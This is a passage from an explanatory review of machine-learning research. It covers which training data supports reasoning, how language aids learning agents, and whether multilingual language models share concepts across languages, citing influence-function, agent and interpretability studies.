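*Towards Fundamental Language Models* (Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) tested 23 existing models, ranging from 135 million to 32 billion parameters. Linguistic skill, measured by tests of vocabulary, grammar and sentence meaning, rose from 0.57 in the smallest model to 0.77 in the best of the largest models. Scores for recalling facts from memory rose from 0.23 to 0.58. Against the logarithm of model size, factual recall rose about twice as steeply as linguistic skill. Model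 size accounted for about 80% of the differences in factual recall but only half of those in linguistic skill. The model that did best on questions about a supplied passage had only 9 billion parameters.

A small model therefore loses facts before it loses language. This is less informative about reasoning, because some of the "linguistic" tests involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, which is a simple inference. The models also came from seven families with different training data, and a comparison of slopes depends on how the tests are scored. Still, the figures suggest that a model can lose many facts without becoming much worse at using the text it is given. If so, the content that matters for reasoning is probably not a stock of facts.

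### Methods that documents demonstrate

The best evidence on what that content might be comes from Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wanted to know which training documents had led a model to give a particular answer. The direct method is to remove one document, train the model again and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do that millions of times. They estimated the effect instead:

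$$\mathcal{I}(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x, \theta)$$

Here $x$ is a document, $\theta$ is the model's weights, $f$ measures the probability the model assigns to its own answer, and $L$ is the model's error on the document. The matrix $H$ describes how the total training error curves as the weights change. The last two terms together estimate how the weights would shift if the document counted for slightly more in training, and the first term converts that shift into a change in the probability of the answer.

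The researchers ranked 5 million documents in this way for 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions, using models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared in the top 500, even when it was somewhere in the 5 million documents.

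The same documents tended to influence the answers to many mathematical questions of the same kind. Every question about the slope of a line between two points uses the formula $(y_2-y_1)/(x_2-x_1)$, so a page that explains it, or a program that computes it, helps with all of them. Such documents repeatedly appeared near the top of the rankings. A typical influential document also had less influence on a mathematical answer than on a factual one. The models seemed to be combining many demonstrations of a method rather than looking up a solution.

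The mathematics was easy: two-step arithmetic, slopes and linear equations. Methods carried over between questions of the same type, which is much narrower than general reasoning. The formula only estimates a document's influence, but Ruis and colleagues checked it on a smaller scale by removing influential documents from later training data. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of documents at random. For these problems, at least, what people wrote matters, and the useful part is their explanations of how to do something.

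### Code and mathematics

Computer code was unusually common among the most influential documents for the mathematical questions, both those that made the model's answer more likely and those that made it less likely. It is hard to say which hypothesis this supports, because code has a strict nested structure, like the brackets, but people also write it to carry out useful procedures.

One result from Yamaguchi and colleagues suggests that structure is not the main thing mathematics contributes. When they raised the share of mathematics in the training mix from 1.3% to 17%, the gain from brackets only changed from 1.9 to 2.0 points. If mathematical text taught a model the same skill as brackets, the added mathematics should have made the brackets redundant. When they removed the web text and left only code and mathematics, the gain fell to 0.2 points. That could mean that code already supplies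 the structure, or that a model trained without ordinary prose can't benefit from the structure on tests written in prose.

The order of training seems to matter little. Stern and colleagues note earlier findings that code can improve reasoning on tasks other than programming, but in their experiments a first stage of code never improved the prediction of text. At the smallest computing budget, it raised a general test score from 0.088 to 0.104, but a first stage of ordinary web text raised it to 0.106. The experiments used code only as preparation, with 1% of the computing budget, so they don't show what a large share of code throughout training would do.

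### Models that stop at 1913

Another way to remove content is to train only on old books and newspapers. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of text from before 1913, about a two-hundredth the size of the Mellum2 corpus. Even the instruction tuning used only vocabulary from historical documents. The model still did reasonably well on tests of language understanding. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes similar models trained on Polish from before 1918. It explains that asking a modern model to write like a nineteenth-century author is no substitute, because the modern model has to avoid using what it learned from later text.

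So a model can manage without a century of facts, including almost everything now known about computers, antibiotics and the structure of DNA. But this doesn't test whether a model needs to learn methods of reasoning from what people wrote. People before 1913 wrote proofs, legal arguments, recipes and scientific papers, and a model could learn a great deal about reasoning from them. A stricter test would keep the same cutoff date and remove the worked arguments. A model whose training text stops in 1913 could also help to test for discovery, because if it derived a result from the 1920s, it could not have copied it.

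### Passing on knowledge and finding it out

Farrell and colleagues mainly distinguish between transmitting knowledge and discovering it, a contrast for which one of them, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, is known. A library, for example, only transmits what people have already discovered. The researchers argue that imitation is worthwhile only because somebody has innovated first. In their account, people discover things because they can perceive a changing world and act on it, build models of it, revise those models when evidence contradicts them, and set themselves new goals.

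Farrell and colleagues compare a language model to a market price, which condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into a number that anyone can use without understanding how the goods are made. Such a summary leaves things out. They expect models to be most accurate about situations that are common in the training data and least accurate about rare or new ones. They attribute made-up answers to the fact that models generate likely text and have no notion of truth or falsity. They deny that more data and computing power will turn models like these into agents that find things out.

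The mathematical results of 2026 are a serious problem for that last claim. Nobody had written a disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture for a model to pass on. Farrell and colleagues can partly answer this, because they predicted that models might uncover connections across human knowledge that no individual had noticed, and this proof made one. But a model also had to find out that the connection held and produce a proof that survived checking. Models that work out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games by trying things are also doing, on a small scale, much of what Farrell and colleagues say only people and other animals can do.

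The cultural view describes a base model better than a model after reasoning training. Rewards for correct answers don't come from culture in the way that text does, even though people choose the problems and build the systems that check the answers. The cultural view can still claim that the models depend on people, since they learned their mathematics from human writing and people had posed the famous problems they solved. But mathematicians also depend on earlier mathematics, and this doesn't mean that they only transmit it.

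### Words as stored discoveries

Lupyan and colleagues hold that vocabulary is itself a piece of culture. If so, nobody can cleanly separate the form of language from its content. They argue that almost everyone can learn a system of number words, though hardly anyone could invent one alone. Words also mark distinctions that aren't obvious in nature, and people who learn these distinctions can combine them in new ways. To predict text well, a model has to learn how the distinctions relate to each other, and so it picks up a compressed picture of the world as people see it, including what causes what.

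The experiments on artificial data are consistent with the view that much of the value of language is in its words. Brackets and automata have structure but no words for causes, quantities or intentions. Most of the experimenters also discarded the artificial vocabulary before training on text, so any benefit had to come from the rest of the network. The gains were small, as we would expect if this view is right. The child's vocabulary in TinyStories and the books from before 1913 both retain thousands of inherited distinctions like these, which would help to explain why models trained on them still perform adequately.

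A simpler view of content also makes these predictions. Perhaps ordinary words matter only because people use them to write down facts and methods, and storing abstractions in single words adds little. Ruis and colleagues' results slightly support this view, since the influential documents set out whole procedures in formulas or code, where individual words matter less. The disguised planning problems also show that a strong model can follow rules stated with random strings for names. But that model had already learned from ordinary language, and it may have needed ordinary words to acquire this skill.

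Researchers could test the two views by replacing "seven", "twelve" and the corresponding numerals in a corpus with "some" or "many" and leaving the rest unchanged, including stories about people who match objects one to one or cut a notch for every sheep. Lupyan and colleagues should expect a model trained on this corpus to be poor at exact quantities, even if its grammar and general knowledge were normal. If the model learned to count from those stories, descriptions of the method would have been enough without the number words.

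## What does language add to an artificial agent that sees and acts?

An artificial agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as one that plays a video game or controls a robot arm. It can learn by trial and error without any language, so researchers can train much the same agent with and without words. Such a close comparison is far harder to make between language models and video models. These experiments also test, on a small scale, Lupyan and colleagues' view that words are valuable because they mark useful distinctions. If they are right, supplying a few of those distinctions should help even an agent that has never learned from written text.

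Words can help an agent in at least four ways. They can name what a group of examples has in common, explain why a choice was right, show when the agent has reached a new kind of situation, or state a goal.

### Learning a concept by describing it

Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017), in *Learning with Latent Language*, showed a network four pictures that matched the same description, such as "a blue shape near a yellow triangle", and asked whether a fifth matched it too. A network that adjusts its weights to fit only four examples can easily learn an accidental pattern. Their network instead had to find a description in words and use it to judge the fifth picture.

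The network first learned from 9,000 other problems, which came with captions, to judge how well a picture $x$ matches a description $w$. For each new problem, a second network proposed ten descriptions, and the program kept the one that made the fewest errors on the examples:

$$w^* = \arg\min_w \sum_j L\big(f(x_j;\eta,w),\,y_j\big)$$

Here $f$ is the network's output, $\eta$ denotes its weights, $y_j$ is the right answer for example $j$, and $L$ measures the error. The network received no description of the new problem.

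The researchers used the same method for text editing, where the network saw five words changed by a hidden rule and had to change a sixth by the same rule. People wrote the descriptions of the training rules. The table gives the percentage of test problems each method got right. Guessing would get 50% on the picture problems.

| Method | Pictures | Text editing |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the new item with the examples, no language | 64 | 62 |
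| The same, but also learn to predict descriptions during training | 64 | 59 |
| Choose a description and apply it | 70 | 76 |

The second method is the important control because it learned from the same descriptions and gained nothing. The descriptions helped only when the network used them as guesses about the rule. A text-editing test supports this. With one proposed description, the network scored 66% on a separate set of problems, the same as the method without language. With 100 proposals to check against the examples, it scored 80%. Much of the benefit therefore came from testing candidate rules. The descriptions could help without being right, since those chosen for the pictures rarely matched the true ones.

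Andreas and colleagues also tested their agent on a treasure hunt, in which the treasure was always at the same distance and direction from some landmark, such as a heart. The agent made up instructions, followed each one for a few attempts, and kept the one that earned the most reward. It soon did better than agents without language. Even a wrong instruction sends the agent to a definite place to dig, which random moves rarely do.

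### Explanations that point to the relevant feature

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, rewarded an agent for picking the odd one out of four objects. One object might be the only green one, while the shapes, textures and sizes came in pairs, so the agent had to compare all four. During training, some agents also had to predict explanations such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". No agent received explanations in the test.

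Agents trained with explanations chose correctly 91% of the time in a two-dimensional world and 93% in a three-dimensional one, compared with 62% and 30% for agents trained without them. In the two-dimensional world, the agents without explanations had learned to use position and, to some extent, colour, but hardly ever shape or texture. Explanations made no difference when only position and colour mattered.

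In another experiment, the correct object in training was unique in colour, shape and texture, so agents could earn the reward by choosing on any of the three. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained without explanations chose by colour 55% of the time. Those whose explanations had mentioned only shape chose by shape 88% of the time, and those given only texture explanations chose by texture 86% of the time. The rewards had been identical, so the explanations determined which rule the agents learned.

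Explanations also helped agents learn to experiment. In each round, only one feature mattered, and the agent had three trials to find out which. In each trial, it could use a "magic wand" to change one feature of one object. On the harder version, agents trained with explanations chose correctly 91% of the time, compared with 25% for agents trained without them.

Other kinds of extra training signal didn't have this effect. Explanations picked at random were useless. Explanations that fitted the room but not the agent's latest action slowed learning in the basic task and didn't help with the wand. Learning to reconstruct the whole image, which contains far more information than a sentence, wasn't enough either.

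These agents knew no English, however. A program produced the sentences by filling in fixed patterns, with one token for each colour, shape or texture. A list of code numbers could have carried the same information. Lampinen and colleagues accept that predictions without language could probably serve the same purpose if they highlighted the same features. The experiments are good evidence that learning which feature matters helps an agent, but weak evidence that the agent has to learn this through language.

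### Rewarding what is new in words

An agent that gets a reward only when it finishes a long task may never finish it by chance. Researchers often add a small reward for reaching new situations, so they have to decide what counts as new.

Suppose an agent is in a room of 100 cells and can hold one of five objects or nothing. Leaving aside where the other objects are, there are $100 \times 6 = 600$ combinations of where the agent is and what it holds. If every new combination earns a reward, the agent can collect 99 rewards by visiting every other cell empty-handed. It can then pick up a cup and collect 100 more by carrying it through every cell.

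Now suppose the agent earns a reward only when the description of what it holds is new. There are six descriptions, and "holding nothing" is true from the start. Walking around earns nothing, so the agent has to pick up an object it hasn't held before, and after five objects the rewards stop. This is a much better way to learn about objects. But if a hidden switch in one corner opens the door, the agent has no incentive to go there, since no description mentions the corner. It also earns nothing for moving closer to an object, so it may wander for a long time before its first reward.

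Tam, Roy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* that an agent rewarded for new images might watch the static on a broken television forever, since every frame is different, although a person would describe every frame as "a TV with no signal". In a simulated house, agents rewarded for new captions were 33% faster at learning to lift objects than agents rewarded for new images. The agents never saw the captions, which affected only the reward during training.

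Captions may help only because there are fewer of them than images. To check, the researchers assigned captions to scenes by a fixed rule based on arbitrary visual features. Each caption remained about as common as before, but it no longer picked out a meaningful kind of situation. In the 600-state room, this would be like keeping the six labels but assigning them by arbitrary features of the view. Agents with the scrambled captions still learned to lift objects faster than agents rewarded for new images, but they failed at the harder tasks of putting an object somewhere and finding one. So a coarser description helps a little even when its categories are arbitrary, but the harder tasks need one that groups situations in a meaningful way.

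Most environments don't come with captions, so Tam and colleagues also used image networks already trained on captioned photographs, and rewarded the agent when such a network's summary of the scene was new. This made learning 50–70% more efficient for lifting and placing and 18–38% more efficient for finding. A network trained only to name the main object in a photograph helped with lifting and placing but hurt finding. This comparison isolates the effect of language less well than the one with scrambled captions, because the two kinds of network had learned from different photographs and because object names are also a form of language.

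Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, added language to two existing exploration methods and tested them on 13 tasks in simple grid worlds and a dungeon game. In the first method, AMIGo, a "teacher" network sets the agent goals of increasing difficulty. The goals are normally places to reach, and the researchers replaced them with messages to trigger, such as "you kill the minotaur!". The second method, NovelD, rewards moves from familiar situations to newer ones, and they added a second reward for messages:

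$$r^{\text{explore}}_t = R(s_t, s_{t-1}) + \lambda\,R(\ell_t, \ell_{t-1}), \qquad R(a,b) = \max\big(N(a)-\alpha N(b),\,0\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the agent's situation at step $t$, $\ell_t$ is the message, $N$ measures how unfamiliar something is, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are constants. The agent gets each reward only the first time it earns it in an attempt.

Adding language raised the average score, excluding the best and worst quarters of the runs, from 0.57 to 0.84 for AMIGo and from 0.41 to 0.76 for NovelD. One hard dungeon task requires the agent to find a wand, pick it up, select it and zap a minotaur in the right direction. Both methods scored zero on this task without language, and 0.85 and 0.75 with it. Every agent in the dungeon game could already read the messages, so the gain there came from using them to guide exploration.

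The weakness in the 600-state example also appeared in practice. When Mu and colleagues removed NovelD's reward for new places and kept only the one for new messages, performance fell. Giving a fixed reward for every message also failed, because most messages, such as "That is a silly thing to zap", are unnecessary. In the wand tasks, a successful agent sees about 60 messages but needs only about 5 to 10 of them.

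### Goals that the agent makes up

Sentences can also describe things that haven't happened yet. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) presents an agent called IMAGINE that uses such sentences to set its own goals. The agent acts in a simple two-dimensional world of animals, plants and furniture, where it can grasp things or try to grow them by bringing food or water. A simulated companion describes what the agent has just done. From these descriptions, the agent learns to judge whether a scene matches a sentence, and it uses that judgment to reward itself.

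IMAGINE invents goals by swapping words. It has encountered "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", which differ in one word, so it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. From "grasp green tree" it then forms "grow green tree", a goal the companion never mentioned. At first it brings plants food and water equally often, as it does for animals. But plants grow only with water, and as the agent practises its invented goals it learns to bring water more often. Fewer than half of its invented goals are possible, so it also attempts impossible ones, such as growing furniture.

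On goals that the companion had never described, agents that invented goals succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 51% for agents that didn't. Goals made of random words brought no significant improvement, so the benefit didn't come from variety alone. The network's design mattered just as much. IMAGINE receives a separate list of features for each object and processes each one in the same way. Agents whose network took in the whole scene at once succeeded only 15% of the time with invented goals and 17% without, so recombining words helped only an agent that could also recombine what it knew about objects.

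Colas and colleagues credit the way language builds sentences from reusable parts. But the agent's sentences were short combinations of an action, a colour and a type of thing, and it could have swapped parts the same way if each goal had been three code numbers.

### Agents built on language models

More recent agents start from a model already trained on huge amounts of text and images. When developers train such a model further to produce actions, the result is a vision-language-action model. These models control robots and game characters, and they handle new objects and scenes far better than early agents trained from scratch.

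*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a game-playing agent built on a Gemini model. It sees the screen as a person would and writes text that software converts into key presses and mouse movements. It learned first from recordings of people playing and a smaller set of examples with reasoning and dialogue added by another Gemini model, and then from rewards. In the games it trained on, it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced players, though it was weaker at fighting and gathering resources.

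The model, the data and the training all changed between SIMA 1 and SIMA 2, so comparing them doesn't test what language adds. SIMA 1 also followed instructions in English, and *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) reports early signs that it could carry basic skills over to unfamiliar games. But it had to learn its English from descriptions of gameplay, whereas SIMA 2 started with everything Gemini had learned.

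Some of what SIMA 2 can do is hard to explain without Gemini's earlier learning. Asked to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato", it wrote that this meant the red house and went there. It follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although its gameplay instructions were in English, and it treats an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji as a request to chop down a tree. These are demonstrations without success rates. Gemini also learned from images, audio and video as well as text.

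People can replace part of an instruction with a picture. Given a sketch of a tree, SIMA 2 found a tree and chopped it down. But the instruction still included a sentence telling it to find the kind of object in the sketch and interact with it "in an appropriate way". The sketch didn't show what was appropriate, so the knowledge that people chop trees came from the model.

*SIMA 2* also describes a larger-scale version of IMAGINE's idea. One Gemini model proposes tasks in an unfamiliar world, another scores the attempts, and the agent learns from the scores. V-JEPA 2, the world model trained without text, could move a robot arm but needed someone to supply the intermediate goals. The comparison suggests that language models are useful for deciding what to do next, but the two systems differ too much to prove it. A proper test would train the same agent on the same recordings, but start from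 a network that had never learned from text and replace the instructions with code numbers or pictures of the desired result.

### Replacing the words with another code

Mu and colleagues made this kind of substitution in smaller agents, replacing each message with an arbitrary number, so that "go to the red door" became 1 and "go to the blue door" became 2. The numbers still grouped situations as before, but no longer showed that the two messages had anything in common. NovelD did about as well with numbers as with words. AMIGo did reasonably well with numbers but 32% better with words, probably because an agent that can go to the red door learns to go to the blue one more easily if the two goals share words. A code with separate numbers for "go to", "red" and "door" might give the same advantage, but Mu and colleagues tested only numbers for whole messages.

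Andreas and colleagues compared people's descriptions of the text-editing rules with regular expressions, a formal notation for patterns in text. When the network had to find the rule itself, it scored slightly higher with ordinary language (80%) than with the notation (76%). They suggest that the variety in people's wording helped the network learn how rules can differ. When the researchers supplied a description of the rule, the network scored 88% with the notation and 75% with ordinary language, partly because some people had written things like "I have no idea".

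*Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022) makes the most direct comparison. To find patterns that people consider natural, the researchers took 4-by-4 boards of red and white tiles and had one person after another fill in a hidden tile so that the board seemed to follow "a very simple rule". They also trained a network to fill in tiles and had it generate boards with similar statistics. People and an agent then had to uncover the red tiles on a board while uncovering as few white ones as possible. People did better on the boards that people had made, while the agent did better on the network's boards, even though it had trained on people's.

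The researchers then also trained the agent to predict a numerical summary of a description of the board. They tried people's descriptions, plain lists of the red tiles' coordinates, and two kinds of program for drawing the board. One kind used only basic commands such as "move" and "turn left". The other could also use new commands that the program-writing system had made from sequences it used repeatedly.

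| What the agent also learned to predict | Boards on which it did better |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The network's |
| Lists of coordinates | The network's |
| The board itself | No clear difference |
| Programs with basic commands only | No clear difference |
| Programs with new commands | People's |
| People's descriptions | People's |

Programs with no English in them made the agent more like people, while coordinates written out in English didn't. Both successful kinds of description used abstraction, meaning that they summed up several tiles as one thing. In one case, the system had made a command for the figure that people called a "U shape". Boards that people described briefly tended to have short programs, but only when the programs could use commands the system had made.

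People's descriptions still produced the best scores on people's boards, so language may have had a further advantage. But a network already trained on a great deal of text summarized the descriptions, and the programs had no such network. The experiment also measured whether the agent resembled people, not whether it was better in general. On the network's boards, the agent trained with people's descriptions did worse than the one trained without them.

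Most of the benefit in these experiments therefore seems to come from good abstractions, whether they are expressed in natural language or as programs. Natural language has a practical advantage because it already contains abstractions for almost any subject. A program-writing system needs someone to design its basic commands for each new kind of problem, which is easy for tiles and very hard for photographs of dogs. Researchers can also combine the two. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes a system that writes possible rules as English sentences and translates them into Python to test them. In 2026, Zeng and colleagues' agents similarly wrote the rules of ARC-AGI-3 games as programs, though these agents too were built on language models.

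People shaped all of the abstractions. Game designers wrote the messages, the researchers decided what the explanations should mention, and the system that made its own drawing commands learned them from boards people had made. It might have found quite different commands if it had learned from the network's boards. An agent without language could in principle find abstractions as useful as those in words, but these experiments don't show one doing so without people choosing what it learns from.

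## Do multilingual models share concepts across languages?

The abstractions that helped artificial agents worked about as well in programs as in English. We can also ask whether a large language model trained on dozens of languages has concepts that don't depend on any one of them. It might have a separate concept of a mill for each language, translate everything into English before working on it, or use one internal pattern for mills whatever the language. If it uses one pattern, it learned its concepts from languages but doesn't process them in any particular language. If it translates everything into English, its processing is more like a person talking silently to themselves.

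### Reading a model halfway through

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. After layer $j$, each token has a list of numbers $h^{(j)}$, called its hidden state. After the last layer, the network multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and turns the results into probabilities. The logit lens applies this final step early:

$$P_j(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\big(U h^{(j)}\big)$$

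The softmax function makes the numbers positive and add up to one. The result is what the model would have predicted if layer $j$ had been its last.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used the logit lens on Llama 2 models, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then gave "fleur". The last layer correctly produced 花, but earlier layers produced "flower", although the prompt contained no English. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the first 40 gave no sensible word on prompts like this. English was most probable from layer 41 to 70, and Chinese became most probable only in the last ten layers.

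The lens detects only the part of a hidden state that lines up with the rows of $U$. On Wendler and colleagues' measure of this alignment, where a typical output word would score 100%, the hidden states scored about 20% until layer 70 and about 30% at the end, so the lens misses most of what the middle layers contain. The researchers are therefore cautious about concluding that the model translates French into English and English into Chinese. They suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, and that the concepts lie closer to English words than to others because the model saw so much English. They also suspect that the way the software cuts text into tokens exaggerates the effect. When the model only had to repeat Chinese words that each had their own token, Chinese appeared in the middle layers alongside English.

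Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, looked at whole sentences and reached a stronger conclusion. As Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". Grammatical words such as "du" did not appear in English first. When the models wrote Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared in the layers for 71% of words in Gemma 2, which the researchers list as trained only on English, and for 41% in Aya 23, which was trained on 23 languages.

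Schut and colleagues also tested whether these states affect what a model writes. They made a steering vector for a topic by subtracting one hidden state from another:

$$v = h(\text{love}) - h(\text{hate})$$

Adding $v$ to the model's hidden states makes it more likely to write about love. Vectors made from English words generally worked best, even compared with vectors made from the language the model was writing in. The researchers infer that models choose their main words in a space centred on English. But if the model was trained on far more English text, English words may just give a cleaner estimate of a concept shared across languages.

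### Carrying a mill into French

Activation patching can test whether a model shares concepts between languages. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) adapted the existing technique for this purpose, and *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the adapted version using mills and skirts as examples.

1. The researchers ask the model to translate the Spanish word "molino" (mill) into English, and the Polish word for mill into Russian. Each prompt includes a few worked examples.
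2. They save the hidden state at the last token of the word for mill, from some layer $j$ onwards, and average the states from the two prompts.
3. They then ask the model to translate the Estonian word "seelik" (skirt) into French. When it reaches the end of "seelik", they replace its hidden states with the averages:

$$h^{(j)}_{\text{seelik}} \leftarrow \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h^{(j)}_{\text{mill},\,i}$$

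Here $k$, the number of source prompts, is two. If the model outputs "jupe", the French for skirt, the patch has had no effect. If it outputs the English or Russian word for mill, the patch has transferred a language along with the concept. If the model has separate Spanish and Polish representations of mill, averaging them should produce an incoherent result. The output "moulin", the French for mill, would be evidence of a shared concept, since the source prompts contained no French and the French prompt did not include the concept of a mill.

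The model does answer "moulin" in this example. Dumas and colleagues found that averaging a concept over several languages even improved the translation, whereas averaging over different prompts in the same two languages did not. They found the same improvement in models from several developers. A model could also define an averaged concept about as well as the word itself, so the result isn't limited to word-for-word translation.

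They also patched the final token of the whole prompt, one layer at a time. The source prompt asked for "book" in Italian, and the other prompt asked for "lemon" in Chinese. With patches in layers up to 11, the output was still the Chinese word for lemon. Between layers 12 and 16, the patch changed the language but not the concept, producing "limone", the Italian for lemon. In later layers it changed both, producing "libro", the Italian for book.

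Körner and colleagues ran a larger and stricter test, with 256 pairs of nouns. Dumas and colleagues had included Chinese words in the source prompts when they wanted a Chinese answer, but Körner and colleagues left out English and both languages of the translation they were trying to change. For most language pairs, the patched model was still at least as accurate as when it translated the word normally.

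They then tried states from prompts in which the model only copied an English word. If the shared concepts were English, these states should have worked best in every answer language. The states did work best early in training when the answer had to be in English. When it had to be in Chinese or Russian, they worked no better than the mixture that excluded English, and sometimes worse. This favours the view that English gives access to a shared concept over the view that the concept is an English word.

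The researchers tested 26 snapshots of EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, from its training on 4 trillion tokens. Shared concepts were already present in early snapshots. The researchers saw no sign of a long initial period in which the model built separate concepts for each language before merging them. The model used the shared concepts better when producing some languages than others, and it did worse on rare words than on common ones.

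Native speakers also checked the answers by hand and found that some apparent improvements were changes in behaviour. The French word "avocat" can mean "lawyer" or "avocado". The model normally translated it as "avocado", which counted as wrong, but with the patch it wrote "attorney". Other languages have different words for the two, so averaging over them removes the ambiguity. This weakens the claim that averaging makes concepts clearer in general. It is weaker evidence against shared concepts, because the states from different languages could resolve an ambiguity in French only if the model could combine them.

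### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Asking a model to translate may encourage it to use whatever its languages have in common, because the task is to find equivalent words. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, avoided this by prompting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in English, French and Chinese to name the opposite of "small".

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, with 30 million "features" that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. They traced which features increased the activity of which others to map a circuit from the prompt to the answer. Features for smallness and opposites activated features for largeness, while other features tracked the language of the prompt and selected the right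 word. Of the 27 features in the shared part of the circuit, 20 were active in all three languages, though only ten were influential enough to stay in all three simplified diagrams.

The researchers then changed one part of the circuit at a time in the original model.

- They replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in each language.
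- They replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, also from an English prompt, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- They replaced the features that tracked the language, and the model gave the same answer in the new language.

The experiment with synonyms is the most interesting for the question of thought, because finding an opposite is an operation, not just a meaning that several words share. The same representation of the operation worked in all three languages. But the researchers had to turn the synonym features up to six times their normal strength, so the experiment shows what the circuit can do under unusual conditions. They also say their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

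To see whether the sharing was widespread, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics and their translations, and divided the number of features active on both versions by the number active on either. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet.

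English still had an advantage. The features for largeness were connected more directly to "large" and "big" than to the French or Chinese words, which relied more on additional language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues describe a multilingual representation with English as its default output. Their findings are close to those of Wendler and colleagues and compatible with most of what Schut and colleagues observed. The researchers disagree mainly over whether a representation that is closest to English should count as English.

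### Training without a dominant language

Nearly all commercial models learn from more English than any other language, so studying them can't show whether models need English to share concepts across languages. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The share of English ranged from 90% down to 20%, with the rest divided equally among the other four languages. They trained another model on equal amounts of those four languages and no English.

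They measured how multilingual each feature was from the share $p_\ell$ of its activity that occurred in each language $\ell$:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{\ell=1}^{5} p_\ell \log p_\ell$$

A feature that responds only to French scores 0, and one that responds equally to all five languages scores 1. A feature that responds equally to French and German but to no other language scores about 0.43.

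In the 12-layer models, scores were low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end, whatever the mixture. The model without English had the same pattern, peaking at layers 5 and 6. The 4-layer models, which learned from translated children's stories, showed no such rise and fall, so Harrasse and colleagues go a little too far when they call the shared middle a property of the architecture. The models are also tiny, with fewer than 200 million parameters. But the result shows that shared representations can form without English or any other dominant language.

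The training mixture did affect how close the shared representations were to English. As the proportion of English rose from 20% to 90%, the overlap between English features and those of other languages rose from 77% to 84%. According to *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025), earlier research found that models trained on Japanese and English lean towards Japanese internally. The language a model favors internally therefore seems to depend on its training data, and English seems to have no special role beyond being so common there.

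Sharing across languages seems to have increased as models improved. In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 20 open models in six languages. They looked for neurons whose removal noticeably changed the model's output, and compared how many mattered in all six languages with how many mattered in only some. The proportion of shared neurons rose with each generation of a model family, along with scores on multilingual tests. The damage from removing a shared neuron also grew relative to the damage from removing one of the others. The researchers take this as a sign of abstract thought, but a neuron that helps with punctuation or keeps the network's activity stable would also matter in every language.

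The languages don't merge completely, either. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) found that Llama 3 represents Dutch and Italian sentences close to English ones in every layer, while Japanese and Korean sentences start further away and stay partly separate even in the middle layers. Tezuka and Inoue assume that the shared space is centred on English, so their study isn't further evidence for that claim.

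### What exactly does a patch carry?

Suppose a model translates a passage well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. Researchers copy a hidden state from the good translation into the bad one, and the output gets closer to the correct English translation. The copied state may have carried the meaning of the passage, or only a signal to write in English. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, separated these possibilities by also copying in a state from a good translation of an unrelated passage, which can carry a signal about the language but not the meaning of the right passage.

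In Gemma 3, which has 34 layers, a patch at layer 16 switched the output to English equally well whether it came from the right passage or an unrelated one. Either patch raised the overlap with the correct English translation by 28.5 points on a 100-point scale. The unrelated patch worked because the model still had the original passage in its prompt. The patch from the right passage began to do better at layer 17.

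The difference was clearer on multiple-choice reading questions that the model had answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Patching from the correct answer produced 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Accuracy after patching from an unrelated question was never much better than guessing. The model selected between closely related languages, such as Swedish and one form of Norwegian, only at about layer 24. Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1 showed the same stages in the same order, although in Llama the changes were gradual and the first two stages were harder to separate.

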